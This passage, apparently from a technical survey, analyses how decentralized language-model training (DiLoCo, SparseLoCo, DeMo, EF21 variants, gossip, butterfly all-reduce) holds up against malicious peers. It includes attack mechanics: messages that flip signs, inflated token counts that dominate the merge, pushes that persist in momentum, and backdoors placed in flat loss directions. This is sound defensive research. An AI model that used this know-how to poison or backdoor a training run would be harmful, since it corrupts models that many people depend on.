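A shorter memory would leave a peer less room to invent the contents of its buffer, apparently with little effect on the loss. Reducing $\beta_e$ from 0.95 to 0.9 halves the most that a buffer can accumulate, and in the 512-million-parameter model at 3.12% density it raised the loss only from 2.70 to 2.71. Sarfi and colleagues also leave the buffer unused during the first 5% of rounds, which slightly improved the loss. Messages from that phase depend only on the current round and the peer's optimizer state.

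Error feedback also conflicts with robust aggregation because a peer subtracts what it sent from its buffer whether or not the aggregator used it. If a median returns zero, the model does not move, but honest peers have already removed their values from their buffers, so those values are lost. Whole messages that a validator rejects are lost in the same way. In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates per round and 16.9 contributed to the aggregate. The published algorithm has no step that returns rejected values to the buffer.

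### DeMo's frequencies and the sign step

DeMo also sends only the largest entries of a local buffer, but these entries are frequencies instead of parameters. At every step, a peer adds its new gradient $G_i$ to its momentum $M_i$ and applies a discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each chunk. The transform rewrites a 64 × 64 block as a sum of 4,096 wave patterns, each of which spans the whole block. The peer sends the strengths of the $k$ strongest patterns and subtracts them from its momentum:

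$$M_i\leftarrow\beta M_i+G_i,\qquad Q_i=\mathrm{Top}_k(\mathrm{DCT}(M_i)),\qquad M_i\leftarrow M_i-s\,\mathrm{DCT}^{-1}(Q_i).$$

The coefficient $s$ can be 1, though Peng and colleagues got better results when they subtracted only a fifth of what was sent. With no subtraction, peers kept sending the same patterns and training suffered. The aggregator adds the messages, reverses the transform and keeps only the signs. Leaving out weight decay, the model update is

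$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\mathrm{DCT}^{-1}\Big(\sum_i Q_i\Big)\Big).$$

When Peng and colleagues trained a model with 1.18 billion parameters, each peer sent 110 MB per step with DeMo at $k=32$ and 3.4 MB at $k=1$, compared with 2,417 MB with AdamW. At most settings, DeMo scored about the same as AdamW or better on three language benchmarks. But on a smaller model, extensively tuned AdamW did better than DeMo for the same number of updates. This last result is closer to that of Sarfi and colleagues, who found DeMo clearly worse.

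A median over the transmitted frequencies fails as it does for SparseLoCo. With DeMo, however, the transform can be reversed separately for each peer, which gives dense updates with a value for nearly every parameter. A median of these would not be zero everywhere. Honest peers' updates would still differ widely, because the transform preserves distances, and Krum would compute exactly the same distances as before. Sarfi and colleagues found that adding the transform to SparseLoCo raised the loss from 2.72 to 2.75, so making dense medians possible there may raise the loss only slightly. None of these papers tests the idea against attackers.

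The sign step moves every parameter by exactly $\eta$, however large a malicious value is. It also gives tiny values full effect when no other values offset them. If peers send values for parameters directly, without DeMo's transform, and only one peer sends a value for a given parameter, 0.000001 moves it as far as 1,000 would. Sarfi and colleagues trained this version of DeMo and reached a loss of 2.87, compared with 2.83 with the transform.

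The transform weakens this attack because each parameter's total then includes waves from every peer, and a malicious message has to outweigh the honest total to reverse its sign. If the decoded honest updates are independent, equal in norm and roughly normally distributed, one malicious message of the same norm, unrelated to the other 19, reverses the sign for about 7% of parameters. Four identical malicious messages among 20 reverse it for 25%.

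Peng and colleagues' main algorithm sums the peers' messages, but a procedure in their convergence analysis divides the total for each frequency by the number of peers that sent it. A frequency that only one peer sends then counts in full, while one that ten peers send counts at a tenth of its total. The sign step does not cancel this difference, because it comes after the frequencies are mixed. With this division, a malicious peer would gain most by choosing frequencies that nobody else sends.

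### Methods with convergence proofs

The methods in this part avoid the problem of empty coordinates by giving the aggregator a memory. In Byzantine-robust variants of EF21, a newer form of error feedback, the server and peer $i$ keep identical copies of a dense vector $g_i$. The peer computes its current gradient or momentum $v_i$ and sends only the compressed difference:

$$c_i=\mathcal C(v_i-g_i),\qquad g_i\leftarrow g_i+c_i .$$

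The server then applies a robust rule to the dense vectors $g_1,\dots,g_n$. A coordinate that a peer leaves out keeps its previous value instead of becoming zero, so a median is taken over one value from every peer.

The table compares the guarantees, omitting constant factors and lower-order terms. It draws on comparisons in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026), and on Gupta and colleagues' theorem for their method, RoSDHB. The third column gives the number of exchanges needed to reduce the gradient's length to $\epsilon$. For BROADCAST, it gives the number needed to get close to the optimum. The last column gives the squared error that remains because peers have different data, where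 $\zeta^2$ measures this heterogeneity.

| Method | Gradients and compression | Exchanges needed | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| BROADCAST | Finite dataset, unbiased compression | $\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\frac{m}{\mu}\right)^2(1+\omega)^{1.5}$ | $(1+\omega)\,\kappa\zeta^2$ |
| Byz-EF21 | Full gradients, largest entries | $\frac{1+\sqrt\kappa}{a\epsilon^2}$ | $(\kappa+\sqrt\kappa)\zeta^2$ |
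| Byz-EF21-SGDM | Batches, largest entries | $\frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^4}\left(\frac{1}{n-f}+\kappa\right)$ | $\kappa\zeta^2$ |
| Byz-DM21 | Batches, largest entries | $\frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^4}\left(\frac{\sqrt{\kappa+1}}{n-f}+(\kappa+1)^{3/2}\right)$ | $\kappa\zeta^2$ |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | Batches, largest entries | $\frac{\sigma}{\epsilon^3}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa+1}{n-f}}+\kappa+1\right)$ | $\kappa\zeta^2$ |
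| RoSDHB | Full gradients, shared random mask | $\frac{d}{k\epsilon^2}$ | $\kappa\zeta^2$ |

Here $a$ is the share of an update's squared length that compression is guaranteed to keep. It is at least $k/d$ when peers send the largest entries. For random selection, $1+\omega=d/k$. In the first row, $m$ is the number of examples per peer and $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards. The RoSDHB row assumes that heterogeneity does not grow with the gradient.

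BROADCAST (Zhu and Ling, 2021) uses the geometric median and requires a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum and curves upwards everywhere. Neural network losses do not meet this condition. The method's remaining error also grows with compression, and random selection at a density of 1/64 multiplies that error by 64.

Liu and colleagues' Byz-EF21-SGDM removed the need for full gradients by adding momentum before compression. Li and colleagues' Byz-DM21 applies momentum twice, which roughly halves the variance of the gradient estimate when the momentum changes slowly. Their proof allows up to half of the peers to be malicious and assumes smooth losses, bounded noise and bounded heterogeneity. Byz-VR-DM21 needs fewer exchanges, but each peer must compute two gradients per step and the loss must be smooth for every sample.

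For these three batch-based methods, the leading terms do not contain $a$, so heavy compression does little harm once $\epsilon$ is small enough. The remaining error vanishes if all honest peers draw from the same data distribution, which is the usual setting for SparseLoCo.

RoSDHB's server keeps a separate momentum vector for each peer, applied after compression. Its proof requires full gradients and a learning rate of at most $k/(23{,}200\,dL)$, where $L$ is the smoothness constant. At Covenant-72B's density, this maximum is about a three-millionth of the rate at which plain gradient descent becomes unstable on a quadratic loss. The matching momentum would average over about 124,000 rounds, whereas Covenant-72B had completed about 3,700 by inner step 110,000, late in its training.

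The experiments used much smaller models and denser messages. Li and colleagues tested logistic regression with 20 peers, eight of them malicious, and messages containing 10% of the coordinates. Both their methods converged quickly under four attacks, including A Little Is Enough. Li and colleagues also report tests on image classifiers.

Gupta and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 12,000 parameters and an image classifier with 11 million, each with ten honest peers. Under inner-product manipulation, RoSDHB reached over 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 44% for Byz-DASHA-PAGE, an earlier method for compressed updates. The lowest densities they tested were 5% on digits and 25% on CIFAR-10. Attackers slowed training more at lower densities, so they may slow a run at 1.56% even more.

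### Why the proofs don't cover SparseLoCo

SparseLoCo averages the sparse messages and keeps no dense copy for each peer, so the central step of the EF21 proofs does not apply to it. The proofs also assume one gradient or momentum update per exchange, not 30 steps of AdamW. Gupta and colleagues leave even the case of several plain SGD steps per exchange to future work. The proofs also require a fixed set of honest peers, whereas Covenant-72B let peers join and leave.

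The two-bit quantiser probably doesn't prevent the EF21 proofs from applying. Replacing the values in a bin with their average never gives a larger squared error than replacing them with zero, so sparsification followed by quantisation is still a type of compression that the proofs allow, although it may keep a smaller share of the update than sparsification alone.

Adding dense copies to SparseLoCo would take 2.9 terabytes for 20 peers and 72 billion parameters, at 16 bits per value. Each of Covenant-72B's peers would need the full set, because they download all selected messages and aggregate them locally. The published EF21 variants also start with an uncompressed message from every peer, which would take a newcomer almost three hours to send at the 110 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues assumed for uploads.

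The copies might also be badly out of date. A peer that sends 1/64 of its coordinates per round refreshes each coordinate once every 64 rounds on average. A DiLoCo pseudo-gradient with a cosine of 0.1 between peers, however, is mostly new noise each round. Slow momentum over many rounds would give the copies a steadier target, but a run of only a few thousand rounds leaves limited time for this. A test on a small language model could compare such a version with ordinary SparseLoCo at the same message size, first without attackers and then with four of the 20 peers malicious.

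## Outer momentum and the outer learning rate

Medians, clipping and filters act before DiLoCo's outer step. Whatever gets past them enters the outer momentum buffer and keeps moving the model for many rounds.

Suppose a malicious peer shifts the average pseudo-gradient by $p$ in one round and then sends nothing more. With plain averaging over $n$ peers, $p$ is the peer's own message divided by $n$. The buffer holds $p$ after that round, $\beta p$ after the next and $\beta^2p$ a round later. DiLoCo's Nesterov step adds $\beta$ times the buffer to the new average, so the model moves by $\alpha(1+\beta)p$ in round 1 and by $\alpha\beta^kp$ in each later round $k$. The total is

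$$\alpha\,(1+\beta+\beta^2+\beta^3+\dots)\,p=\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}\,p .$$

At DiLoCo's settings, $\alpha=0.7$ and $\beta=0.9$, this comes to $7p$.

| Round | Movement in this round | Total so far | Share of the final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.90 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 2.41 | 34% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 3.28 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.24 | 4.80 | 69% |
| 21 | 0.08 | 6.31 | 90% |
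| 50 | 0.004 | 6.97 | Over 99% |

After the first round, 81% of the peer's push ($\beta^2$) has yet to be applied. Expelling the peer then does not stop the rest, because the push is already in the shared momentum buffer. Applying 90% of the push takes 21 rounds, which would be a sixth of the run in the main DiLoCo experiment.

### Does momentum amplify an attack?

The factor of 7 applies equally to honest and malicious updates, so it doesn't change their relative size. With 20 peers, one of them malicious, and a cosine of 0.1 between honest updates, an honest pseudo-gradient is 3.16 times as long as the signal it contains. A malicious message of that length adds 0.16 signal lengths to the average, while the 19 honest peers together add 0.95. Momentum eventually increases these to 1.1 and 6.7, so the attack remains 17% as large as the honest signal.

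Momentum amplifies a consistent signal more than it amplifies noise. In a long run, the outer step multiplies anything that points the same way every round by 7, but multiplies noise that is independent between rounds by only 1.86, because that noise partly cancels in the momentum buffer. This helps the honest signal stand out, but it equally helps an attacker who pushes in the same direction every round.

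The attacker's strength relative to the honest peers grows only if the honest signal changes direction while the malicious direction stays fixed. Suppose the honest signal has a cosine of 0.9 with the previous round's signal, 0.81 with the one before, and so on. The part of the outer step that points along the current signal is then 4.0 times the signal, instead of the 7 times it would be if the direction were constant, because older contributions point partly in other directions. A fixed malicious direction is still multiplied by 7, so its relative strength rises by a factor of 1.7. There seem to be no published measurements of how fast the honest signal changes direction in a real DiLoCo run.

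### When the loss pushes back

The calculation so far assumes that honest peers don't react to the displacement, but they do in directions where the loss curves upwards. Let $q$ be the fraction of a displacement that the honest peers' average pseudo-gradient would correct in one round. The table shows what happens after a single malicious push of length 1 on a quadratic loss, with DiLoCo's outer settings and no noise.

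| Correction per round, $q$ | Largest displacement | Passes the starting point | Largest swing the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | Approaches 7 | Never | None |
| 1% | 4.1, in round 12 | Round 48 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 2.0, in round 4 | Round 11 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 1.3, in round 1 | Round 3 | 0.29 |

The momentum buffer causes the swings. While the model is displaced, corrections from honest workers accumulate in the buffer, and they keep moving the model after it has returned to where it started. At these settings, the model overshoots in any direction where $q$ exceeds about 0.4%. With $\alpha=0.7$ and no momentum, the displacement would start at 0.7 and shrink steadily.

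If a malicious peer repeats its push $p$ every round, the model settles where the honest correction cancels the push, at a displacement of $p/q$ regardless of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $q=10\%$, that is $10p$. DiLoCo's momentum moves the model about halfway there in three rounds and makes it overshoot to $13.7p$ before it settles. Without momentum, the model takes ten rounds to get halfway at the same outer learning rate.

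In curved directions, the outer optimizer determines how quickly a steady attack moves the model but not where the model settles. In flat directions, the model never settles and drifts by $\alpha/(1-\beta)$ times the attack's push every round. A backdoor that barely affects the ordinary loss would probably lie mostly in flat directions.

### Cleaning the buffer after an expulsion

An operator who expels a peer can deal with that peer's remaining contribution to the momentum buffer in several ways. The options below follow from the update formula, but none of the DiLoCo papers discussed here tests them.

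**Setting the buffer to zero** stops the rest of the push but also discards the honest momentum. If the honest signal is steady, the outer step falls from 7 times the signal to 1.33 times, then recovers as shown in the "total so far" column of the first table. The total loss is $\beta^2/(1-\beta)=8.1$ normal rounds of progress, or about 4,000 inner steps at $H=500$ and 240 at $H=30$. Frequent resets would therefore slow training considerably, and an attacker with many disposable identities could try to provoke them.

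**Subtracting the peer's contribution** is less disruptive if the operator has kept that peer's messages. With plain averaging, a message $\Delta$ sent $j$ rounds ago has left $\beta^j\Delta/n$ in the buffer, which the operator can subtract exactly. With a median or another non-linear rule, the operator has to rerun the aggregation for the affected rounds without the expelled peer. Neither method fully undoes the attack, because honest peers have since trained from a displaced model, and this has affected their updates.

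Restoring a checkpoint works only if the checkpoint includes the outer momentum buffer. If the operators detect the attack immediately and restore the old parameters but keep the current buffer, they remove the 1.33 that has already arrived, but the remaining 5.67 still arrives over the next rounds.

### Momentum kept by each peer

DiLoCo aggregates pseudo-gradients first and then applies momentum to the result. With worker momentum, each peer instead keeps its own momentum buffer, and the aggregation rule combines the buffers. The order makes no difference if the rule is a plain average, but it matters for robust rules because it determines how much the honest peers' inputs differ from one another.

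*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* explains the benefit. A peer's momentum is a running average of about $1/(1-\beta)$ past gradients, so independent noise in it partly cancels. The noise variance eventually falls to $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ of its original value. At $\beta=0.9$ this is 1/19, which reduces the spread among honest peers to 23% of its original size. Averaging does not shrink a malicious push that points the same way every round, so an attacker who wants to stay within the honest spread must make that push about 4.4 times smaller.

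According to the paper's theory, momentum should also be longer and the learning rate smaller as the share of malicious workers grows. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, momentum generally improved every aggregation rule tested, not just centered clipping.

*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021) tested worker momentum in 736 training configurations with two attacks and six defences, repeating each configuration five times. Whenever an attack had cut the best accuracy by at least 20%, worker momentum raised it, and in more than 60% of those cases it recovered at least 20%.

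*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* gives a proof that holds for any share of malicious peers below one half. The proof relies on honest peers' momentums moving closer together during training. In the paper's image-classification tests, combining worker momentum with a robust aggregation rule worked best, and either one alone did poorly against some attacks.

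Li and colleagues point out that worker momentum lags behind when the gradient changes, because it tracks a weighted average of past gradients rather than the current one. The proofs also depend on the choice of inner optimizer. For Muon, Malinovsky and colleagues show that noise from different peers cancels in the Euclidean norm, then convert the result to the norm Muon needs, because calculating directly in that norm would be invalid.

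All these results concern peers that exchange a message after every step. AdamW's inner momentum covers too few steps to average noise across DiLoCo's rounds, so each peer would have to keep its own copy of the outer momentum.

### Local outer momentum in DiLoCo

Sarfi and colleagues trained language models this way to test whether error feedback could replace outer momentum in SparseLoCo. In their variant, each peer applies the Nesterov formula to its own pseudo-gradients and sends the result, and the peers average these messages.

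| Version | Final loss |
|---|---|
| DiLoCo with one shared momentum buffer | 2.760 |
| Momentum kept by each peer | 2.759 |
| Momentum kept by each peer, largest 25% of entries removed every round | 2.761 |
| No outer momentum | 2.868 |

Shared and local outer momentum should match exactly. Sarfi and colleagues prove that if all buffers start at zero, the average of the local buffers always equals the shared buffer, because both are the same weighted sum. Local momentum needs no extra memory, since typical DiLoCo implementations already store a copy of the outer momentum on every peer. Dropping outer momentum to avoid its persistence raises the loss by 0.108, which is more than the gap between DiLoCo and data-parallel AdamW.

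The equivalence no longer holds when a median replaces the average. Suppose three honest peers report the following values for one parameter, perhaps because a rare word appears in each peer's data in a different round.

| | Peer 1 | Peer 2 | Peer 3 | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Local buffers after round 3 | 2.43 | 2.70 | 3.00 | 2.71 | 2.70 |

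Taking the median before applying momentum gives zero every round, so the shared buffer stays at zero. If each peer applies momentum first, the median of their buffers is 2.70, almost the same as the average. Local momentum therefore lets a median keep information that reaches honest peers at different times.

The noise model gives a rough estimate of how much a robust DiLoCo could gain from local outer momentum. With a steady signal and independent noise, local momentum at $\beta=0.9$ raises a cosine of 0.1 between honest messages to 0.61, and a cosine of 0.01 to 0.13. When the cosine starts at 0.1, a robust rule without local momentum needs a $\kappa$ below about 0.12 to guarantee progress. Local momentum raises that limit to about 1.7, which the trimmed mean's proven $\kappa$ satisfies with one or two malicious peers among 17. Without local momentum, its proven $\kappa$ is too high even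 with one.

Local buffers also weaken malicious messages of ordinary length. A peer that pushes in one direction every round can push 3.2 times as hard as the signal in one honest update when the buffer is shared, but only 1.3 times as hard when buffers are local. The push also stops when the peer is expelled, because its buffer is removed with it, and only the effect of the step already taken remains in the shared model.

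These gains depend on conditions that a real run may not meet:

- The signal has to stay steady for roughly ten rounds, which is 5,000 inner steps at $H=500$.
- Peers need similar data, because averaging over rounds does not remove the constant bias from a peer's own data.
- Membership has to be stable. An honest newcomer starts with an empty buffer, and its first message would be only about half as long as the others.

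A local buffer is also private state that a malicious peer can fake. The aggregator could avoid this by collecting ordinary pseudo-gradients and computing each peer's momentum buffer itself. The mathematics is the same, but the storage grows with the number of peers. Sarfi and colleagues used only honest peers and plain averaging, so nobody has yet shown that local outer momentum protects a language model from malicious peers.

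SparseLoCo has no shared momentum buffer, so a malicious message moves the model only once. Sarfi and colleagues also tried sparse messages with DiLoCo's shared momentum, and quality dropped sharply at low densities. They suspect that the momentum preserved the directions of the largest entries, which then dominated later updates. If so, the persistence that an attacker would exploit also harms training with sparse messages when every worker is honest.

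### Choosing the outer learning rate

Khaled and colleagues' theory explains why the best outer learning rate can be above or below 1. They assume a convex loss, peers with the same data distribution and plain SGD in the inner steps. Without outer momentum, the remaining loss after $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{D^2}{\eta\alpha TH}+\frac{\eta\sigma^2\max(1,\alpha)}{n}+L\eta^2\sigma^2H,$$

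where $D$ is the distance from the starting point to the optimum. Raising $\alpha$ towards 1 shrinks the first term at no cost to the others. Above 1, faster progress comes with more noise, and the inner learning rate $\eta$ has to be smaller. A high $\alpha$ can therefore make up for an inner rate that is too low, but a low $\alpha$ cannot rescue one that is too high.

Khaled and colleagues prove that $\alpha/(1-\beta)$ takes the place of $\alpha$ when the outer step uses ordinary momentum. DiLoCo's 0.7 is then effectively a rate of 7, the same factor as in the attack calculation. A second theorem shows that values of $\alpha$ below 1 can help when noise dominates, which they expect towards the end of training. On a 50-parameter quadratic, the best $\alpha$ fell from 1.0 to 0.1 as they added noise. For language models of up to one billion parameters, they tuned $\alpha$ to 0.7 with Nesterov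 momentum and 2.0 with schedule-free SGD, which averages past parameters instead of following a learning-rate schedule.

Agarwala proves that, for linear regression with a single peer and under mild conditions, training with some value of $\alpha$ above 1 and a smaller inner learning rate converges faster than SGD at its best learning rate. Large values of $\alpha$ also make training less stable.

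An operator who changes the inner and outer learning rates also has to adjust a fixed clipping radius. If the inner rate is halved and the outer rate doubled, honest workers make about the same progress, but a malicious message with norm equal to the old radius has twice the effect.

Language-model experiments suggest that the exact outer learning rate $\alpha$ matters less than the momentum. *SNOO*, which applies DiLoCo's outer step to a single peer, reports near-optimal results for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.8. A momentum of 0.9 gave the best result when $H$ was well chosen but was sensitive to $H$. A momentum of 0.5 was less sensitive but consistently worse.

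Lower momentum would make the effect of a malicious push fade sooner. The share of the effect that comes after the first round falls from 81% at $\beta=0.9$ to 56% at 0.75 and 25% at 0.5. A $\beta$ of 0.75 may be a reasonable compromise. With that value, $\alpha=0.8$ and $H=100$, a 300-million-parameter model reached the final loss of an AdamW run in 78% as many steps. That test had only one peer, so a run with many peers might need a different setting.

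Lowering $\alpha$ gives the operators more time to notice an attack, but it slows progress from honest workers equally. In the original DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues found that gradually reducing $\alpha$ made little difference to the final model. They were already reducing the inner learning rate during training, which made the pseudo-gradients smaller.

Lidin and colleagues cut Covenant-72B's $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.65 at about 110,000 inner steps, when the loss and several other metrics had begun to level off, and found that it helped. They did this to improve training rather than security, but it also reduced the effect of each malicious message by 35%.

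The improvement fits Khaled and colleagues' prediction for training dominated by noise, although the run had no comparison that kept $\alpha$ at 1. It is also weak evidence that ordinary noise, rather than a steady attack, caused the plateau, because a smaller $\alpha$ would not change the displacement $p/q$ that such an attack eventually produces. However, an attack could have been present alongside the noise.

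## Which party sees each peer's update

Medians, trimmed means and clipping rules all take the peers' separate updates as input. Plain averaging needs only their sum, and the most efficient ways to compute a sum never collect the separate updates in one place. The way peers exchange updates therefore determines whether a robust rule can run and whom the peers must trust to run it.

### Ring all-reduce

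Ring all-reduce is a common way to compute DiLoCo's average. Each of $n$ peers cuts its update into $n$ parts. Each peer passes one part to the next peer in the ring, which adds its own values and passes on the running total at the next step. After $n-1$ steps, each peer holds the finished sum for one part, and another $n-1$ steps carry these sums to every peer. In total, each peer sends $2(n-1)/n$ times the size of its update, which is 1.9 times with 20 peers and always less than twice.

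Peers add their updates together as they pass them along, so the separate values are lost. Suppose three peers hold the values 0.2, 0.4 and −3.6 for one parameter. The third peer receives 0.6, the sum of the first two values, and adds its own, so every peer ends up with the total, −3.0. The median is 0.2, but no peer has all three values needed to compute it.

A malicious peer can also change a running total after honest peers have added to it, or pass on a false final sum. The peer can stop a round by going silent, because a single failed link can abort the whole exchange, as Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) note in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*.

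### Sending every message to every peer

In an all-gather, peers forward messages unchanged until every peer has all of them. Each peer can then run the same robust rule on the same inputs and arrive at the same model, so no peer has to trust an aggregator. However, each peer must receive $n-1$ full messages.

The table gives the traffic for 20 peers training a 512-million-parameter model. The figures are based on the message sizes and numbers of exchanges that Sarfi and colleagues report for eight peers, on the assumption that both stay the same with 20.

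| Exchange | Each peer receives | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Total over the run | Separate updates visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, ring all-reduce | 0.97 GB | 78 s | 159 GB | No |
| DiLoCo, all-gather | 9.7 GB | 13 min | 1,587 GB | Yes |
| SparseLoCo at 3.12% density, all-gather | 327 MB | 26 s | 53 GB | Yes |
| SparseLoCo at 0.78% density, all-gather | 104 MB | 8 s | 17 GB | Yes |
| DeMo at 3.12% density, all-gather | 761 MB | 61 s | 1,860 GB | Yes |
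| DeMo at 0.78% density, all-gather | 190 MB | 15 s | 465 GB | Yes |

All-gather traffic grows with the number of peers, while ring all-reduce traffic barely does. With up to 59 peers, compression to 3.12% density still lets SparseLoCo's all-gather show every peer each update using less traffic than DiLoCo's ring all-reduce. A coordinate-wise median of such sparse messages is zero almost everywhere, but the peers can still compare whole messages, for example by checking their lengths or looking for duplicates.

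Sarfi and colleagues note that SparseLoCo can run over ring all-reduce as a drop-in replacement for DiLoCo. This would keep its lower loss but hide the peers' separate messages again, so the two kinds of exchange are not interchangeable in an open training run.

Visibility also helps attackers, since a peer that uploads last can first read the honest peers' messages. To prevent this, every peer could publish a hash of its message before anyone reveals a message. The hash is a short fingerprint that would expose any later change to the message.

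### A central synchroniser

A central server can collect every update while each peer sends and receives only one message. But the server has to handle all the traffic, which is 10 GB in each direction per round for 20 dense updates of this size, and every peer has to trust the server.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, use a central server, the "syncer", to keep slow or broken hardware from holding up a run. The peers, or "learners", train without waiting for one another:

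1. Each learner keeps reporting how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update from the syncer.
2. The model has 24 fragments. One fragment is due at each step, so each comes up every 24 steps.
3. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum $K$, have reported. It then allows a short grace window for others to join, using time that would otherwise be idle.
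4. It collects the fragment from these learners, merges their versions, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result to all learners.

In the merge, a learner's weight is

$$w=\text{tokens}\times\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}} .$$

In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight learners spent 88% of the available time on useful training, compared with 58% for data parallelism that drops failed machines. The resulting five-billion-parameter models scored almost the same on text benchmarks (69.8 and 69.7). The simulated failures made learners slow or absent, but none sent a false update.

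The paper does not assume untrusted learners, and its design would need several changes to handle them. These changes follow from the algorithm but have not been tested.

**The syncer would have to check the reported counts.** With eight equal learners, one that reports ten times its true token count gets 93% of the total weight, and one that reports a single step instead of 24 gets 77%. Even if clipped to normal length, its update would still dominate the average. The syncer could weight all learners equally or count the tokens it assigns.

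**The quorum would have to be larger.** Most of the experiments used a quorum of $K=1$. In a test with chips of different speeds and no grace window, the syncer usually collected one learner's update at a time, and a robust rule cannot protect an aggregate built from one update. If $f$ of the $n$ learners are malicious, an honest majority requires more than $2f$ updates. Without a deadline, the syncer can't wait for more than $n-f$ updates, because the malicious learners may stay silent. Both conditions can hold only if $n>3f$, so eight learners could include at most two malicious ones.

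**The merge would need a different length rule.** Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that learners' pseudo-gradients were almost perpendicular, though often not in the token embeddings, so averaging shortens them. Outside the embeddings, the syncer averages the directions and lengths separately, then gives the combined direction the average length. This limits one learner's influence on the direction but not on the length. If seven learners send updates of length 1 and an eighth sends one of length 1,000, the merged update has a length of about 126. Using the median length would keep it at 1.

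Recovery would need protection because a learner returning from a long failure copies its parameters and optimizer state directly from another learner. A malicious donor could send false values without the syncer seeing them. The syncer's fragments would replace the parameters within about 24 steps, but nothing replaces the optimizer state.

The system logs which learners took part and when messages arrived, so operators can replay a run bit for bit, which could help with audits. If operators also kept the submitted fragments, they could compare a suspect learner's fragments with the replay, though they would have to repeat that learner's training.

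### Gossip between neighbours

In gossip, each peer averages only with its neighbours, so the peers' models stay similar but not identical. Koneputugodage and colleagues split DiLoCo's exchange into two mixing steps. Mix1 averages the parameters from the previous outer step while peers train on the next round. Mix2 averages the new pseudo-gradients, and peers must wait for it to finish. Either step can cover all peers or only random pairs. With 20 peers, one exchange in random pairs reduces the expected squared disagreement to 47% of its previous value.

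For plain SGD under strong assumptions, they bound the average squared distance between two peers by

$$2\eta^2\sigma^2H\left(1+\frac{\rho_2}{1-\rho_1}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the inner learning rate, $\sigma^2$ the gradient noise, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ the shares of squared disagreement that remain after Mix1 and Mix2. Ordinary DiLoCo's bound is $2\eta^2\sigma^2H$. A global Mix1 without Mix2 doubles it, but peers never have to wait. On language models of up to about a billion parameters, the gossip versions made better use of the hardware than DiLoCo, and their training progress ranged from comparable to closely matching. These tests did not include malicious peers.

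Pairwise averaging does not protect against malicious peers. As with any plain average, a malicious partner that knows the honest peer's values can set the result to anything it likes. A pair has no honest majority to counter it, and the honest peer passes on the corrupted values in later exchanges. A malicious peer can also make the honest peers' values diverge by sending each neighbour a different message.

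*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) derives how many malicious peers robust gossip can tolerate. Let $b$ be the largest total weight of malicious neighbours around any honest peer, and let $\mu$ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest peers' network, which is low when only a few links join two parts of it. If $2b\ge\mu$, no algorithm can guarantee that communication brings honest peers closer to their true average in every network with those values. When every peer is connected to every other, the malicious share must be below one third.

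Their practical rule clips the differences between a peer's parameters and those of its neighbours. With equal link weights and $f$ malicious neighbours, it shortens the longest differences to the length of the $2f$-th longest. The proof requires $4b<\mu$, which in a fully connected network means that fewer than one fifth of peers are malicious. With 20 peers, the proof covers up to three malicious ones. The theoretical limit is six for gossip and nine for robust rules on a trusted server.

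Sparse networks do much worse under this analysis. Twenty honest peers in a ring with link weights of 1 have a connectivity of about 0.1, but tolerating even one malicious neighbour requires a connectivity above 2. Some networks may tolerate more than this general condition suggests. Gaucher and colleagues tested their rule on plain averaging tasks and on training digit and image classifiers, with peers exchanging parameters after every step. Applying the rule to DiLoCo is an extrapolation, and honest peers' updates would differ more after longer rounds.

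### Butterfly all-reduce with clipping and checks

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to run a robust rule without a trusted server, using almost the same bandwidth as ring all-reduce. The method builds on butterfly all-reduce, in which every peer cuts its update into $n$ parts and sends part $j$ directly to peer $j$. Peer $j$ combines all the peers' versions of part $j$ and returns the result to everyone. With 20 peers, each sends 1.9 times the size of its update, as in a ring, but unlike in a ring, each sees every peer's separate values for one twentieth of the model.

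Each peer applies centered clipping to its part and repeats it until the result stops changing. A malicious peer could return a false result for its part, or submit a false gradient of its own. The protocol checks for both:

1. Before sending anything, every peer publishes hashes of its parts, so it cannot change them later.
2. Each peer combines the versions of its part, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
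3. The peers draw a random number together. Each publishes the hash of a secret random string and then reveals the string, so nobody can choose a string in response to the others.
4. The random number determines a direction $z$ for testing the clipped results.
5. The same number selects a few validators. Each skips its own next gradient and recomputes another peer's from public data and a known random seed.

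The test in step 4 uses the fact that the clipped differences cancel at the correct result $x$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i-x)\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|g_i-x\|}\right)=0,$$

where $g_i$ is peer $i$'s version of the part and $\tau$ the clipping radius. Every peer publishes the inner product of its own term with $z$, and these numbers must add up to zero. If they are honest, a wrong $x$ has zero probability of passing. Colluding peers could publish false numbers to hide a wrong result, but the validators check these numbers too.

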